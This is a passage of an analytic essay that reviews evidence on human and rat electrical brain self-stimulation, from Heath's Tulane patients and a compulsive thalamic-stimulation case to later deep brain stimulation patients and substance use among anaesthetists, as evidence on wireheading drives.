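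Heath thought that people with schizophrenia might be ill because they could not feel pleasure, and that an electrical current in the septal region could give them pleasure. According to The New York Review of Books, he told a symposium in 1952 that 13 of his first 19 patients had improved markedly or significantly. Other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group and might not have put the electrodes where he thought. Two patients died of brain abscesses after the operation, and others had seizures or infections. Before any of his patients had a button to deliver the current themselves, Heath already believed that it gave pleasure and had based a treatment on that belief.

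Heath used the term "septal region" for a large area. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* lists its structures, which include the septal nuclei, the preoptic area near the hypothalamus, and the inner part of the ventral striatum, where the nucleus accumbens lies. Berridge and Kringelbach compared Heath's sites with those of Olds and Milner and concluded that both were in or near the nucleus accumbens. So the patients had electrodes in roughly the right place for a test of wireheading, though nobody recorded how their dopamine neurons responded.

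We know little about what Heath told his patients. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, examine an experiment that his group published in *Science* in 1963. The subject was a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia who had electrodes in eight brain structures. He could choose when to press a lever or a button, each of which switched on one electrode, but the researchers kept changing which electrode it was and how strong the current would be. They had labelled some sites "rewarding" and others "aversive". Koivuniemi and Otto point out that the researchers never say he consented or understood the purpose.

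Other patients had more freedom. Heath sent some of them home with portable stimulators that they could use as they liked.

### Two men with portable stimulators

In another 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath described two patients who could stimulate their own brains as part of their treatment. He asked them what the current felt like, which is impossible in experiments on rats. He concluded that people will press the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

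HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, a text by the brain-implant researcher José Delgado, reports that one of the men had narcolepsy, a condition in which people fall asleep without warning. For 17 weeks, he wore a small stimulator that counted how often he chose each of several brain sites. He chose the septal site most. He said that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often became impatient and anxious. Pressing the septal button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. The second man, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed stimulating the septal region, and it often gave him sexual thoughts.

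The man with narcolepsy had at least three reasons to press the button. The current felt good, it seemed to be leading to something better that never came, and it kept him awake. His counter recorded only the total number of presses, not the reason for each. If he pressed 50 times in an afternoon, he might have been enjoying the feeling, trying to finish what the first press had started, or trying to stay awake.

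His case is still some of the better evidence from Tulane. He used the device for months instead of hours, could choose among several sites, and described a mixture of good and bad feelings. A patient inventing a report to please a doctor who believed in pleasure centres would not have described that mixture.

### Patient B-19

The patient writers cite most often is a man Heath called B-19. He was 24 and had epilepsy, severe depression and a long history of drug use. His father, a former army officer, thought him a coward and a failure. The military had discharged B-19 after a month for "homosexual tendencies". He told Heath that he lived with the idea of suicide every day.

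B-19 agreed to take part under coercive conditions, while he was in police custody for possessing marijuana and living on a locked psychiatric ward. Heath wanted to make him heterosexual. Being gay is not an illness, and a man in custody could not freely consent to brain surgery meant to change his sexuality.

Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 report. Heath gave patient B-19 a push-button device for limited periods. B-19 pressed the button for the septal region 1,200 times in one session, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third, and he protested each time the staff took the device away. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth toward others and sexual arousal. Heath also described B-19 as having a compulsion to masturbate.

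In the three-hour session with 1,500 presses, B-19 pressed about 500 times an hour, or once every seven seconds. Many of Olds's rats pressed much faster.

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Rat, part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Rat, rear of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Rat, front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Rat, below the septal region (one animal) | about 750 |
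| Rat, front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| B-19, septal region | about 500 |

We can't treat the rates as measures of desire, because the currents differed and a man can do things other than press a button. But B-19's rate is in the range for rats with electrodes toward the front of the brain, and those rats slowed down when they had all day to press. A three-hour session is too short to show whether he would have continued until he collapsed or lost interest by evening.

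After these sessions Heath showed B-19 a pornographic film of a man and a woman. B-19 had found such a film repellent before the operation, but now it aroused him. Heath then got permission from the Louisiana attorney general to hire a 21-year-old prostitute, who had sex with B-19 in the laboratory while Heath stimulated B-19's brain and recorded its activity. Heath counted this as a success and said B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on that claim. Elliot Valenstein, a neuropsychologist who criticised the Tulane research in the 1970s, accused Heath of lacking controls and of reading what he wanted into the data.

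#### How the setting affects the evidence

B-19 had good reason to say what Heath hoped to hear, because Heath influenced how long he stayed on the ward and perhaps what happened to him afterwards. The protests are also hard to interpret. A ward offers few pleasures and even fewer choices, so a man in custody who has been allowed to control one thing may object to losing it even if he does not enjoy it much.

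The experiment's aim further distorts the evidence. Heath tried to produce pleasure and then associate it with women, so his treatment could work only if the current was pleasant. He therefore had as much interest in finding that B-19 liked the current as in finding that he liked women, and there are serious doubts about the second finding. B-19 also knew which changes would count as progress.

The number of button presses is the most reliable fact in the case, because counting them leaves less room for anyone's hopes to affect the result. But Heath's own 1963 paper had already shown that we can't infer from a high count why someone is pressing.

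### Did the electrodes give pleasure?

Berridge and Kringelbach think that most of the famous "pleasure electrodes" made people and rats want things without making them like anything more. Their argument began with a 1991 experiment by Berridge and Valenstein. Researchers already knew that a current in the side of the hypothalamus made rats eat, and a popular explanation was that it made food taste better. Berridge and Valenstein switched on the current and watched the rats' faces. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they did not lick their lips more often at a sweet taste. Some gaped and shook their heads, as rats do at something bitter.

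Experiments on dopamine gave similar results. Xiaoxi Zhuang bred mice without the dopamine transporter, the protein that cocaine binds to, so their brains always had unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran toward sweets faster than normal mice did but licked their lips less when they got them. The BBC's *The science of addiction* describes an experiment in which Berridge put a metal stick that gave a mild electric shock in a rat's cage. A normal rat touches the stick once or twice and then stays away. When Berridge activated the rat's dopamine system, the rat sniffed and nuzzled the stick, got a shock, and went back to touch it again.

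Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge that a current might be pleasant in itself without making sugar taste better, so the sweet taste experiment can't rule out that the current was pleasant. The shock stick experiment helps to address this possibility, since it is hard to believe that the rat enjoyed the shocks. But Berridge activated the dopamine system himself, so a defender of the older view could say that the rat felt wonderful and associated the feeling with the stick.

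For people, the argument rests on what they said. In *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2008) point out that Heath never quotes B-19 as calling the current pleasant, and that the word "pleasure" comes from Heath's summary. The current brought B-19 close to an orgasm but never produced one. It did not replace sex for him but made him want it more, just as it made him want to press the button more. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the current made him want whatever he was perceiving at the time, especially the button and the act of pressing it. A person in that state might say that life suddenly seemed more attractive, and a doctor might record this as "pleasure". Berridge and Kringelbach see the same pattern in a 1986 case of a pain patient who stimulated herself compulsively at home.

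Olds also came to have doubts. In his last publication, in 1977, he asked whether the brain sites that rats would work to stimulate shared a property of the kind the word "pleasure" implies. He answered that the question was still open and deserved further study.

#### The case for the older view

Heath never quoted a happy exclamation from B-19, but that is weak evidence that B-19 never made one, because psychiatrists usually summarise what patients tell them. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, also say that the stimulation led to pleasure, euphoria and relaxation, which B-19 reported and they could observe in his behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with Berridge and Kringelbach's statement that nobody described him as showing any behavioural signs of pleasure.

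The lack of orgasm is also weak evidence that the stimulation wasn't pleasant. Heath reported in 1964 that septal stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees, and that none of them had reached orgasm. Most people would call sexual arousal pleasant, at least for a while, and many pleasures leave a person wanting something more. The man with narcolepsy explicitly said that the stimulation felt good.

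Heath described other patients who had been almost catatonic with despair but smiled, talked and even giggled while the current was on. When he put the neurotransmitter acetylcholine into the septal region of a woman with epilepsy, she became mildly euphoric within about fifteen minutes and then had repeated orgasms. He did this at least fourteen times. Her case shows that something in the region can produce intense pleasure, but it is poor evidence about electrical stimulation, because a chemical and a current do not act on the same cells in the same way.

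However, the BBC reports that Heath expected B-19 to use words such as "fantastic" or "amazing". When B-19 didn't, Heath wondered whether he was simply bad at expressing his feelings. If the report is accurate, it is the best evidence for Berridge and Kringelbach's view, because B-19 sounded unenthusiastic even though all the pressure on him was to say that he enjoyed the current.

Later patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens also fit Berridge and Kringelbach's view. In a German study from 2008, people with severe depression usually could not tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one of them remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he visited it the day after the operation. However, Kringelbach has treated an amputee in whom brainstem stimulation relieved pain and caused deep pleasure. He and Berridge do not deny that stimulation through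 some electrodes may be pleasant.

The current most likely gave B-19 some pleasant feelings, most of them sexual, and a desire to press the button that was stronger than those feelings would explain. Heath claimed more than this, whereas Berridge and Kringelbach write as if B-19 felt no pleasure at all.

### What the patients were pressing for

A person with such a button might value the feeling, the button or the neural event, or might only want relief from something worse. Relief was clearly part of the motive for the man with narcolepsy, and it may have been a large part for B-19 too. He was thinking about suicide every day, and the sessions greatly improved his mood. Heath's patients generally got worse again when the current stopped, which would have given them a reason to want it back.

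The feeling is the next most plausible answer. Both men reported a mostly sexual one. B-19's was directed at something besides itself, since he went on to want sex with other people. On Morillo's theory, he should have lost interest in sex once he had a more direct source of pleasure.

If Berridge and Kringelbach are right, B-19 also wanted the button, in the sense that it attracted him whether or not he expected to enjoy pressing it. The credit view predicts this too, because the button was in front of him at each surprising burst of reward. But it also predicts that he would want the button more each time he used it, and his totals of 1,200, 1,500 and 900 do not show a steady rise. Olds's rats gave up on the lever soon after the current stopped, so the lever alone was not enough to keep them pressing. Heath could have tested whether the same was true of B-19 by secretly disconnecting the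 wire and timing how long he kept pressing.

There is no sign that any of these patients valued the neural event itself. The German patients who could not feel their current come closest to a test, but they had agreed to it as a treatment for depression.

Heath also did not find out how much his patients would have given up for the stimulation. The rats crossed an electrified grid for it, which shows more than a weak drive. B-19 gave up only three hours to make his 1,500 presses, on a ward where he had little else to do. If we count the feeling as the signal, the sessions are compatible with a weak wireheading drive, but they cannot show a strong one.

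#### After the button was gone

The maze experiment showed that the rats still wanted the current after a night without it. The man with narcolepsy kept using his stimulator for 17 weeks, but he had it with him all that time and it was treating his illness. B-19 protested when the staff took the device away, but Heath's account of his later life mentions an affair and no search for another electrode. If B-19 had wanted the current above everything else, we would expect him to have kept asking for it long after the experiment, and Heath, who was proud of the effect, would have had good reason to report it.

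This argument is weak, because Heath was trying to change B-19's sexuality and may not have been interested in whether he missed the button. Also, a patient who went home without his electrodes had no way to get the current back, unlike someone who has given up cocaine but knows where to buy it.

#### What the patients knew

B-19 had wires coming out of his head and a button that changed how he felt within seconds, so he must have known that the current caused the feelings. On the evidence view, he should therefore have discounted them, but he pressed the button 1,500 times and complained when he had to stop. De Font-Reaulx could fairly reply that B-19 was in despair and had no reason to discount relief, which is worth having whatever its source. That reply works less well for the man with narcolepsy, who kept pressing impatiently although he knew from experience that the next press would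 not bring the orgasm either.

Rats pressed for stimulation faster than B-19 did without knowing anything about the mechanism, so such knowledge was certainly not necessary. It is harder to say whether it affected the patients who had it, because Heath did not compare patients who were told about the reward system with patients who were not. Any explanation he gave would have been his own theory, that the current produced pleasure in a brain that had too little of it. A patient who believed him might have pressed in search of pleasure that the stimulation could not fully provide.

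## Later patients who controlled or requested their own stimulation

Robert Heath did not find out how much his patients would give up for brain stimulation. In 1986, another group of doctors described a 48-year-old woman who had neglected her family, her health and almost every other activity to stimulate her own brain. Two later patients in Europe wanted much less. Each asked for a setting that made them happy, but their doctors refused.

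### A pain patient with a dial

The woman had suffered severe back and leg pain for more than ten years after a slipped disc. *The Erotic Button* describes many failed treatments, including antidepressants, acupuncture, an operation on four of her vertebrae and another that cut nerve fibres in her spinal cord. Methadone, an opioid, gave her limited relief. She also had a history of alcohol abuse, and according to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*, she sometimes took more opioid painkillers than prescribed.

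Around 1979, surgeons put an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals. It relieved her pain for six months and then stopped working. Four years later they tried again, in a part of the right thalamus that handles touch and other sensations from the left side of the body. The pain became manageable, but only for a few months.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) reports that the second electrode also gave her erotic sensations. She set the strength of the current with a dial. According to the paper's account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, she left the current on at 75 percent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never led to orgasm.

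At her worst, she did this all day. She stopped looking after herself and her family, and she developed an ulcer that would not heal on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued through several episodes of a racing heart, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years she became almost completely inactive, with frequent anxiety attacks, a feeling of being detached from herself, and periods of compulsive water drinking.

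When Portenoy and colleagues tested her, the current made the left side of her body weak and numb, and made her worse at verbal tasks but better at spatial ones. *The Erotic Button* adds that her memory score had fallen from about 96 before the compulsive use to 64, and rose only to 73 with the current on. The electrode may not have caused the whole decline, since she had also been through years of pain, opioid use and inactivity.

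At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, says that her family eventually pressed her to seek help. Nobody has published what happened to her afterwards.

#### What she was after

Her behaviour looks like a strong wireheading drive, because she sacrificed so much for the current. Pain relief does not explain it, since the pain came back within months and she kept using the stimulator. She also tampered with the device to make the current stronger, which she would have had no reason to do if she only wanted to turn the dial.

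But the current may not have produced her reward signal directly. Her electrode was in a part of the brain that handles bodily sensation, not in a reward area. The current may have created a feeling like being touched, which her brain then rewarded as it would a real touch, much as a brain rewards the taste of an artificial sweetener. It could still have produced the signal directly, because brain scans showed that it increased activity on both sides of her brain, well beyond the place where it entered.

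It is also unclear how much she enjoyed the stimulation. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) quote the original report, which describes erotic feelings mixed with anxiety, extreme thirst, and waves of heat and cold. They find no evidence of distinct pleasure and think the electrode made her want stimulation without liking it, as they believe happened to Heath's patient B-19. *The Erotic Button* quotes Berridge as saying that there was "a massive explanatory gap" between her experience and her desire to repeat it.

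The patient probably felt some pleasure, but much less than we would expect from her behaviour. Berridge and Kringelbach go too far in finding none, since Portenoy and colleagues called her response pleasurable and she called it "pleasant discomfort". *The Erotic Button* mentions withdrawal symptoms when her family took the stimulator away, so later on she may have used it partly to avoid feeling worse.

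If she had discovered what she wanted all along, as the target view predicts, she would have had no reason to ask her family to hide the device. The evidence view explains her pleas better than her behaviour. She knew that she was producing the feelings herself by turning a dial, and she seems to have judged that they were not worth the harm, but she kept turning it. The credit view explains the behaviour most easily, since an unexpected and intense sensation followed her own action, and she then repeated that action many times.

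### How rare her case was

Many other people had electrodes implanted for pain in those decades. In *Treatment of chronic pain by deep brain stimulation* (1987), Levy, Lamb and Adams followed 141 patients for an average of 80 months. Stimulation relieved pain in 83 of them at first, and 42 still had significant relief at the end. The major complications they list are wound infections in 12 percent of patients, bleeding in the brain in 3.5 percent, and one death; compulsive use is not among them.

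When something happens to nobody in a group of n people, the true rate is unlikely to be higher than about 3/n. So if none of the 141 patients became compulsive users, the true rate of compulsive use is probably no higher than about 3/141, or 2.1 percent. However, only 84 of the patients had the kind of pain that the team treated mainly through the sensory thalamus, where the woman's electrode was. For them the limit is about 3/84, or 3.6 percent.

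A more recent study, *Centromedian–Parafascicular and Somatosensory Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 33 people with long-term thalamic electrodes for an average of about five years. Eleven needed further surgery because of equipment problems. The main results again list no cases of compulsive use. Adding these patients to the 84 lowers the limit to 3/117, or 2.6 percent.

The true figure is probably much lower. *Deep brain stimulation versus motor cortex stimulation for neuropathic pain* describes another trial with 196 patients, which brings the total in just three groups to 370. One published case of this severity among at least 370 patients suggests a rate of a few in a thousand or less. This is a guess, because doctors measuring pain may not have asked about erotic feelings, and patients may have been too embarrassed to mention them.

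Even an accurate rate would not measure how well people resist a rewarding current. Most pain patients may never have felt anything like what she felt, and without that sensation they could hardly become addicted to it. We would need to know how many patients enjoyed the current and could turn it up, and how many of those lost control.

Her history matters too. If one in ten of Levy's patients had a history of addiction, that would be 14 people. Even if none of them became compulsive users, the true rate for people like them could be as high as 3/14, or 21 percent. A low overall rate therefore doesn't show that the risk is low for a pain patient who already drinks too much.

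Some cases are milder. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease, reported in 2005, who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" feeling, and grew fond of it. Gizmodo mentions a man with Tourette's syndrome who got erections when he used his thalamic stimulator. Neither account describes stimulation seriously disrupting the man's life, so a person can apparently enjoy a side effect of it without organising their life around it.

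The man with Parkinson's disease got his feeling from switching the current on and off, and the woman with the dial added bursts to a current that was already running. Both seem to have sought changes in the current. We would expect this if the feeling depended on a prediction error, which fades once a reward becomes predictable. But nerve cells also respond less to any constant stimulus, so the pattern could have a simpler cause.

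### The Tübingen patient

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a German man of 33 with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier, and the treatment had worked fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. The table shows his answers, as reported in Nautilus. The last column is happiness minus anxiety, a crude way of combining them.

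| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety | Happiness minus anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 3 volts | about normal | about normal | no figures |
| 4 volts | 10 | none | 9 or 10 |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 | 3 at most |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control, and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal and did not drain the $5,000 battery too fast.

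The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their mood to rise when something good happens. The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts.

Like the woman with the dial, he had electrodes that could produce intense feelings, and he knew from experience what a stronger current would do. She tampered with her device to get a stronger current, but he said he found the strongest setting a bit too much. He asked only to be a little happier, although 4 volts had taken him to the top of the scale the day before.

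His request is good evidence that his drive toward the feeling was weak. He wanted more of it when he thought he could have it without much downside, and he accepted a refusal. The request is weaker evidence about his drive toward the signal, because 5 volts may not have produced more reward signal than 4. A stronger current spreads further and can cause anxiety by activating nearby tissue. We do not know whether he would have accepted twice the signal without the anxiety.

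We also do not know how much the feeling came to matter to him later. He stopped coming for check-ups after a short time, and Frank wonders whether he found a doctor willing to make him happy. That is speculation, and he might have stayed away because he was annoyed or well. Batteries like his last three to five years, so he would eventually have needed a doctor to keep the stimulation going.

Synofzik and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with using electrodes to make healthy people happier, but they object on practical grounds. Nobody has shown that the extra happiness benefits people, the possible harms are severe, and the treatment is expensive. They also point out that a small change in the settings can turn a healthy good mood into hypomania, a state of excessive energy and elation that can harm a person's life.

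They compare the electrode to a pacemaker, whose settings patients do not choose. Frank objects that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the patient knew best how he felt at 4 volts, but he had experienced that setting only briefly, in a hospital, and nobody could tell him what a month of it would do to his work or friendships.

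### A patient who was happy but still ill

In 2007, the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described a different request to a Dutch newspaper. He was treating a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose compulsions did not improve after the operation. At one setting of the stimulator, however, she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the current as it was because she finally felt well. Denys answered that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the stimulator off.

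Her case separates the feeling the stimulation produced from its effect on symptoms. The Tübingen patient's happiness rose as his anxiety fell, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted more happiness or less anxiety. This woman wanted the current even though her symptoms were as bad as before by her doctor's measure, so she cannot have been choosing it as a cure for her compulsions.

She still may not have wanted pleasure for its own sake. She said she "finally" felt well, so she had been feeling ill, and the current may have lifted a depression that came with her disorder. Or her compulsions may have continued but bothered her less. Either would be a medical benefit that a count of her symptoms might not show. Either way, the reason she gave for requesting the current was how she felt. If it had kept her dopamine neurons just as active without changing her mood, she would have had no reason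 to ask for it.

Her situation also differs from life in Nozick's experience machine because the electrode did not make her believe anything false, and she could see that she still had her compulsions. The electrode was more like the pleasure pill that about half of people in one survey said they would accept. The philosopher Wayne Sumner thinks that happiness counts as well-being if it is authentic, meaning that a person is satisfied with her life, knows the facts about it, and judges it by her own values. By that standard, the patient's happiness could count if she knew where it came from and still thought that her life was going better.

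It might fail the same standard if she looked at the hours she lost to her compulsions and concluded that nothing important had improved. Denys could have tested this by leaving the current on for a few weeks and asking her again.

### Whether patients will demand more and more

The neurologist Helen Mayberg warned in her interview with Frank that doctors who stimulate the reward system "will wind up with people who demand more and more current." In 2005, she and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, in which they stimulated an area of the cortex that is too active in depressed people. She sees depression as a kind of psychological pain and thinks that her treatment removes the pain without adding pleasure.

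One of Mayberg's patients, a woman who had once had an alcohol problem, went home expecting her electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. She wanted that feeling and was disappointed when the device did something else. Mayberg had to explain that the feeling wouldn't come.

The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, disagrees with Mayberg about depression. He thinks its central symptom is the loss of pleasure, and he and the surgeon Volker Coenen stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that carries dopamine fibres. Rats readily press a lever to receive current there. Yet Schlaepfer told Frank that he had never seen hypomania in these patients, and that the worst effect of too much current was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

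Schlaepfer's report counts against the idea that any current in the reward system makes people crave more. It does not fully answer Mayberg, though, because people can want more current without becoming hypomanic. The Tübingen patient was calm and felt normal when he asked for more. We need to know from Schlaepfer how many of his patients asked for a higher setting, why, and what they did when he said no.

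Doctors in other studies have seen hypomania when they adjusted the current. In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, a study of ten patients, two became euphoric, talkative and overactive. Their doctors reduced or stopped the current after some hours, and the symptoms disappeared at once without further problems. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a review of brain surgery for addiction, lists several patients whose doctors changed their settings because of hypomania. So electrodes in and around the reward system can produce elation without leaving a lasting demand for current.

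One reason may be that these patients do not press anything. Berridge and Kringelbach explain that a computer now usually delivers the pulses whatever the patient does, and that many patients cannot change them. On the credit view, this should matter a great deal. When the current runs day and night, no particular action comes just before the reward, and the patient soon expects the feeling anyway. Mayberg's warning is then more plausible for patients who have a dial than for those without one.

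#### Patients with remote controls

Some patients still control their own stimulation, usually within limits. *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations*, an account of spinal stimulators for pain, explains that patients could adjust even the early devices, but only within a range their doctor had set. With such a limit, the woman with the dial could still have used her stimulator all day, but would have found it harder to get a stronger current.

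Patients who turn up the current today often have an ordinary medical reason. *Testing of symmetric biphasic stimulation in Vim-DBS ET patients* reports that a patient with a tremor raised the current by remote control because the treatment was wearing off. The stronger current impaired the patient's coordination, and the patient fell twice. The patient overused the stimulation, but did so to steady their hands.

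Engineers have also begun to build devices that adjust the stimulation automatically, instead of leaving this to doctors or patients. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight people tried a device that measures brain activity and changes the current to match. Six chose to keep it. They reported better overall well-being during two weeks of adaptive current than during two weeks of constant current, although they knew which they were getting. These people seem to have cared about how they felt and moved, not about controlling the current themselves.

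No recent study appears to have measured how often patients with electrodes in reward areas use their controls for pleasure. Manufacturers could record every adjustment, as the counter on Heath's portable stimulator did in the 1960s, and doctors could ask patients why they made each one. Without such records, Mayberg's warning is based mostly on what experts know about drug addiction, and Schlaepfer's reassurance on what he has seen in his own clinic.

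### Requests made under stimulation

If a current changes what a person wants, her request for more of it might be only a side effect. Some wants that appear during stimulation do look like side effects. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a woman who fell in love with two neurologists and bought so many clothes that her family wanted to take away her credit card. She also came to believe that her sons were plotting against her. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* mentions a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current.

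*The Erotic Button* describes Berridge's work with rats that kept returning to a rod that shocked them. A beam of light activated their reward circuits whenever they came near the rod. The rats could also press a lever that activated the same circuits without a shock, but they ignored it and went back to the rod. They had come to want the rod and not the stimulation itself, though this want depended on the stimulation. When the experimenters turned off the light, the rats buried the rod, as rats normally do with something that has hurt them.

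But we cannot dismiss a request merely because stimulation helped cause it. Every desire has causes in the brain, and a hungry man's request for lunch is no less his own because hormones made him hungry. The philosopher David DeGrazia suggests a better standard, as do the philosophers Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel: a changed trait or outlook belongs to a person if she knows how the change came about and identifies with it afterwards.

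A patient's later approval of the change is hard to interpret because the stimulation may still be affecting her judgment. If it makes her content, it could also make her content with having the electrode. We could ask for her approval before the operation, but she would then know the feeling only by description.

A more direct test is to switch the current off and ask again. If the patient no longer wants the higher setting, the want was probably like the rats' interest in the rod. If she still wants it and can explain why, we have more reason to treat it as something she values. This test isn't neutral either, because the patient is ill without the current. At 1 volt the Tübingen patient rated his anxiety at 8, and anyone that anxious would have a good reason to ask for a higher voltage. The answers are most informative when they agree across several settings.

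By this standard, the Tübingen patient's request looks fairly trustworthy. He made it at 3 volts, when he felt normal, and was relying on his memory of a stronger current. He could explain what he wanted and for how long, and he could accept a refusal. Denys's patient is harder to judge, because she asked while the current was making her happy. Denys then turned it off, and his account does not include what she wanted the next morning.

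A patient can also ask for stimulation to change what he wants. *A single case report of STN-DBS for severe crack-cocaine dependence* describes a man who was due to have electrodes implanted to treat his addiction. Two days before the operation, he left the hospital and relapsed. Nine days later, he came back and asked to rejoin the study. He had not yet received any stimulation, so it cannot have caused his request for help against a craving.

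The woman with the dial had the opposite problem, since the electrode was the source of her craving. When she begged her family to take the stimulator away, she resembled the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wishes he did not want it. Yet she demanded it back after a break, when the current was off, so the current cannot have been causing those demands at the time. Two years of use had left her with a desire that lasted without it, much as rats that ran a maze for stimulation still wanted it after a night without any. Switching off the current and asking what she wanted would have shown only that she still craved it. Her doctors could have learned more about whether she valued the stimulation by asking whether she wanted to go on craving it.

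## Drug use among people who understand the pharmacology

Anaesthetists routinely give patients fentanyl, an opioid 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. They know how it acts on the brain and how large a dose stops a person breathing. If understanding the reward system made people want to stimulate it, we would expect many anaesthetists to take drugs, since they have easy access to them at work.

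### How many anaesthetists develop a disorder

In *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009*, Warner, Berge and colleagues (2013) searched the records of 44,612 doctors who began anaesthesia training in the United States. They looked for substance use disorder, meaning drug or alcohol use that involves dependence, danger, or trouble at work, at home or with the law. They found it in 384 trainees, or 0.86 percent. Together the trainees spent 177,848 years in training, so the yearly rate was about 2.2 per thousand.

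The records include the substance for 242 of these cases. Of those trainees, 57 percent had injected opioids (mostly fentanyl), 35 percent had misused alcohol, and 12 percent had used cocaine. Drug use killed 28 people during training. Among those who survived after someone discovered their drug use, an estimated 43 percent relapsed within 30 years.

Warner and colleagues (2020), in *Substance Use Disorder in Physicians after Completion of Training in Anesthesiology*, studied 44,736 doctors who had finished anesthesiology training without a known substance use disorder. They estimated that 1.6 percent would develop one over a 30-year career. Of the 601 who had already developed one, 114 had died of it.

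These studies count only people who died or whose problem reached the board that certifies anaesthetists, and many problems never reached it. The board had a possible drug problem on file for only two of the 28 trainees who died. Yet even if the records missed nine cases out of ten, more than 90 percent of the trainees would have gone through training without a disorder.

We can't compare these figures with surveys of the general public, which also count people whose drinking or drug use has never come to official notice. When researchers survey doctors in the same way, the rates look fairly ordinary. *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians* gives a lifetime rate of 15.4 percent for American doctors and 12.6 percent for the general population, while the American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Physician Health Programs* (2025) gives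 10 to 12 percent for doctors. Most of the problem is alcohol. *The prevalence of substance use disorders in American physicians* (2015) describes a survey of 7,288 doctors in which 12.9 percent of the men and 21.4 percent of the women met the criteria for alcohol abuse or dependence, but few abused prescription drugs or used illegal ones. Only 27 percent of the doctors who received the survey completed it, and those hiding a drinking or drug problem may have been the least likely to respond.

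Doctors differ from other people in which drugs they use. Merlo and Gold (2008), in *Prescription Opioid Abuse and Dependence Among Physicians*, report that about 3 percent of American doctors smoked, compared with 21 percent of the public. But in a 1992 survey, between 12 and 23 percent of doctors said they had used prescription opioids, compared with 1 to 4 percent of the public. Some of those doctors were presumably taking them for pain.

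### Knowledge, access, stress and detection

Textbooks on the reward system use cocaine as a standard example, so medical students probably know more about how it works than about how most other illegal drugs work. Yet according to *Substance Misuse Among Medical Students, Resident Physicians, and Fellow Physicians*, surveys since the 1990s have found that medical students use less cocaine, cannabis and tobacco than the general population. Their use of alcohol and benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, is at least as high. The cocaine result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who learn the mechanism will try to trigger it, though medical students also have more to lose from an arrest than most people their age.

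Access to drugs seems to matter more than knowledge of how they work. Anaesthetists had almost three times the risk of drug-related death that internists (doctors who treat adults without surgery) had, according to an analysis of deaths between 1979 and 1995 that Warner and colleagues discuss in their later study. Internists also learn how opioids work, but they seldom handle syringes of fentanyl.

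Two studies of the same American workers help separate the effect of access to drugs from a general weakness for drugs and alcohol. Researchers surveyed 1.8 million people in 2008 and tracked deaths among them until the end of 2019. *Fatal Drug Overdose Risks of Health Care Workers in the United States* (2023) covers overdoses, and *Alcohol-Related Deaths of US Health Care Workers* (Olfson, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2024) covers alcohol. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a health care worker had twice the risk of someone outside health care of similar age, sex, income and education.

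| Occupation | Hazard ratio for fatal overdose (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for alcohol-related death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.61 (0.19 to 1.93) | 0.65 (0.32 to 1.34) |
| Health technicians | 1.13 (0.75 to 1.68) | 0.75 (0.53 to 1.06) |
| Support workers | 1.60 (1.19 to 2.16) | 1.01 (0.77 to 1.33) |
| Registered nurses | 2.22 (1.57 to 3.13) | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56) |
| Social and behavioural health workers | 2.55 (1.74 to 3.73) | 1.17 (0.83 to 1.65) |

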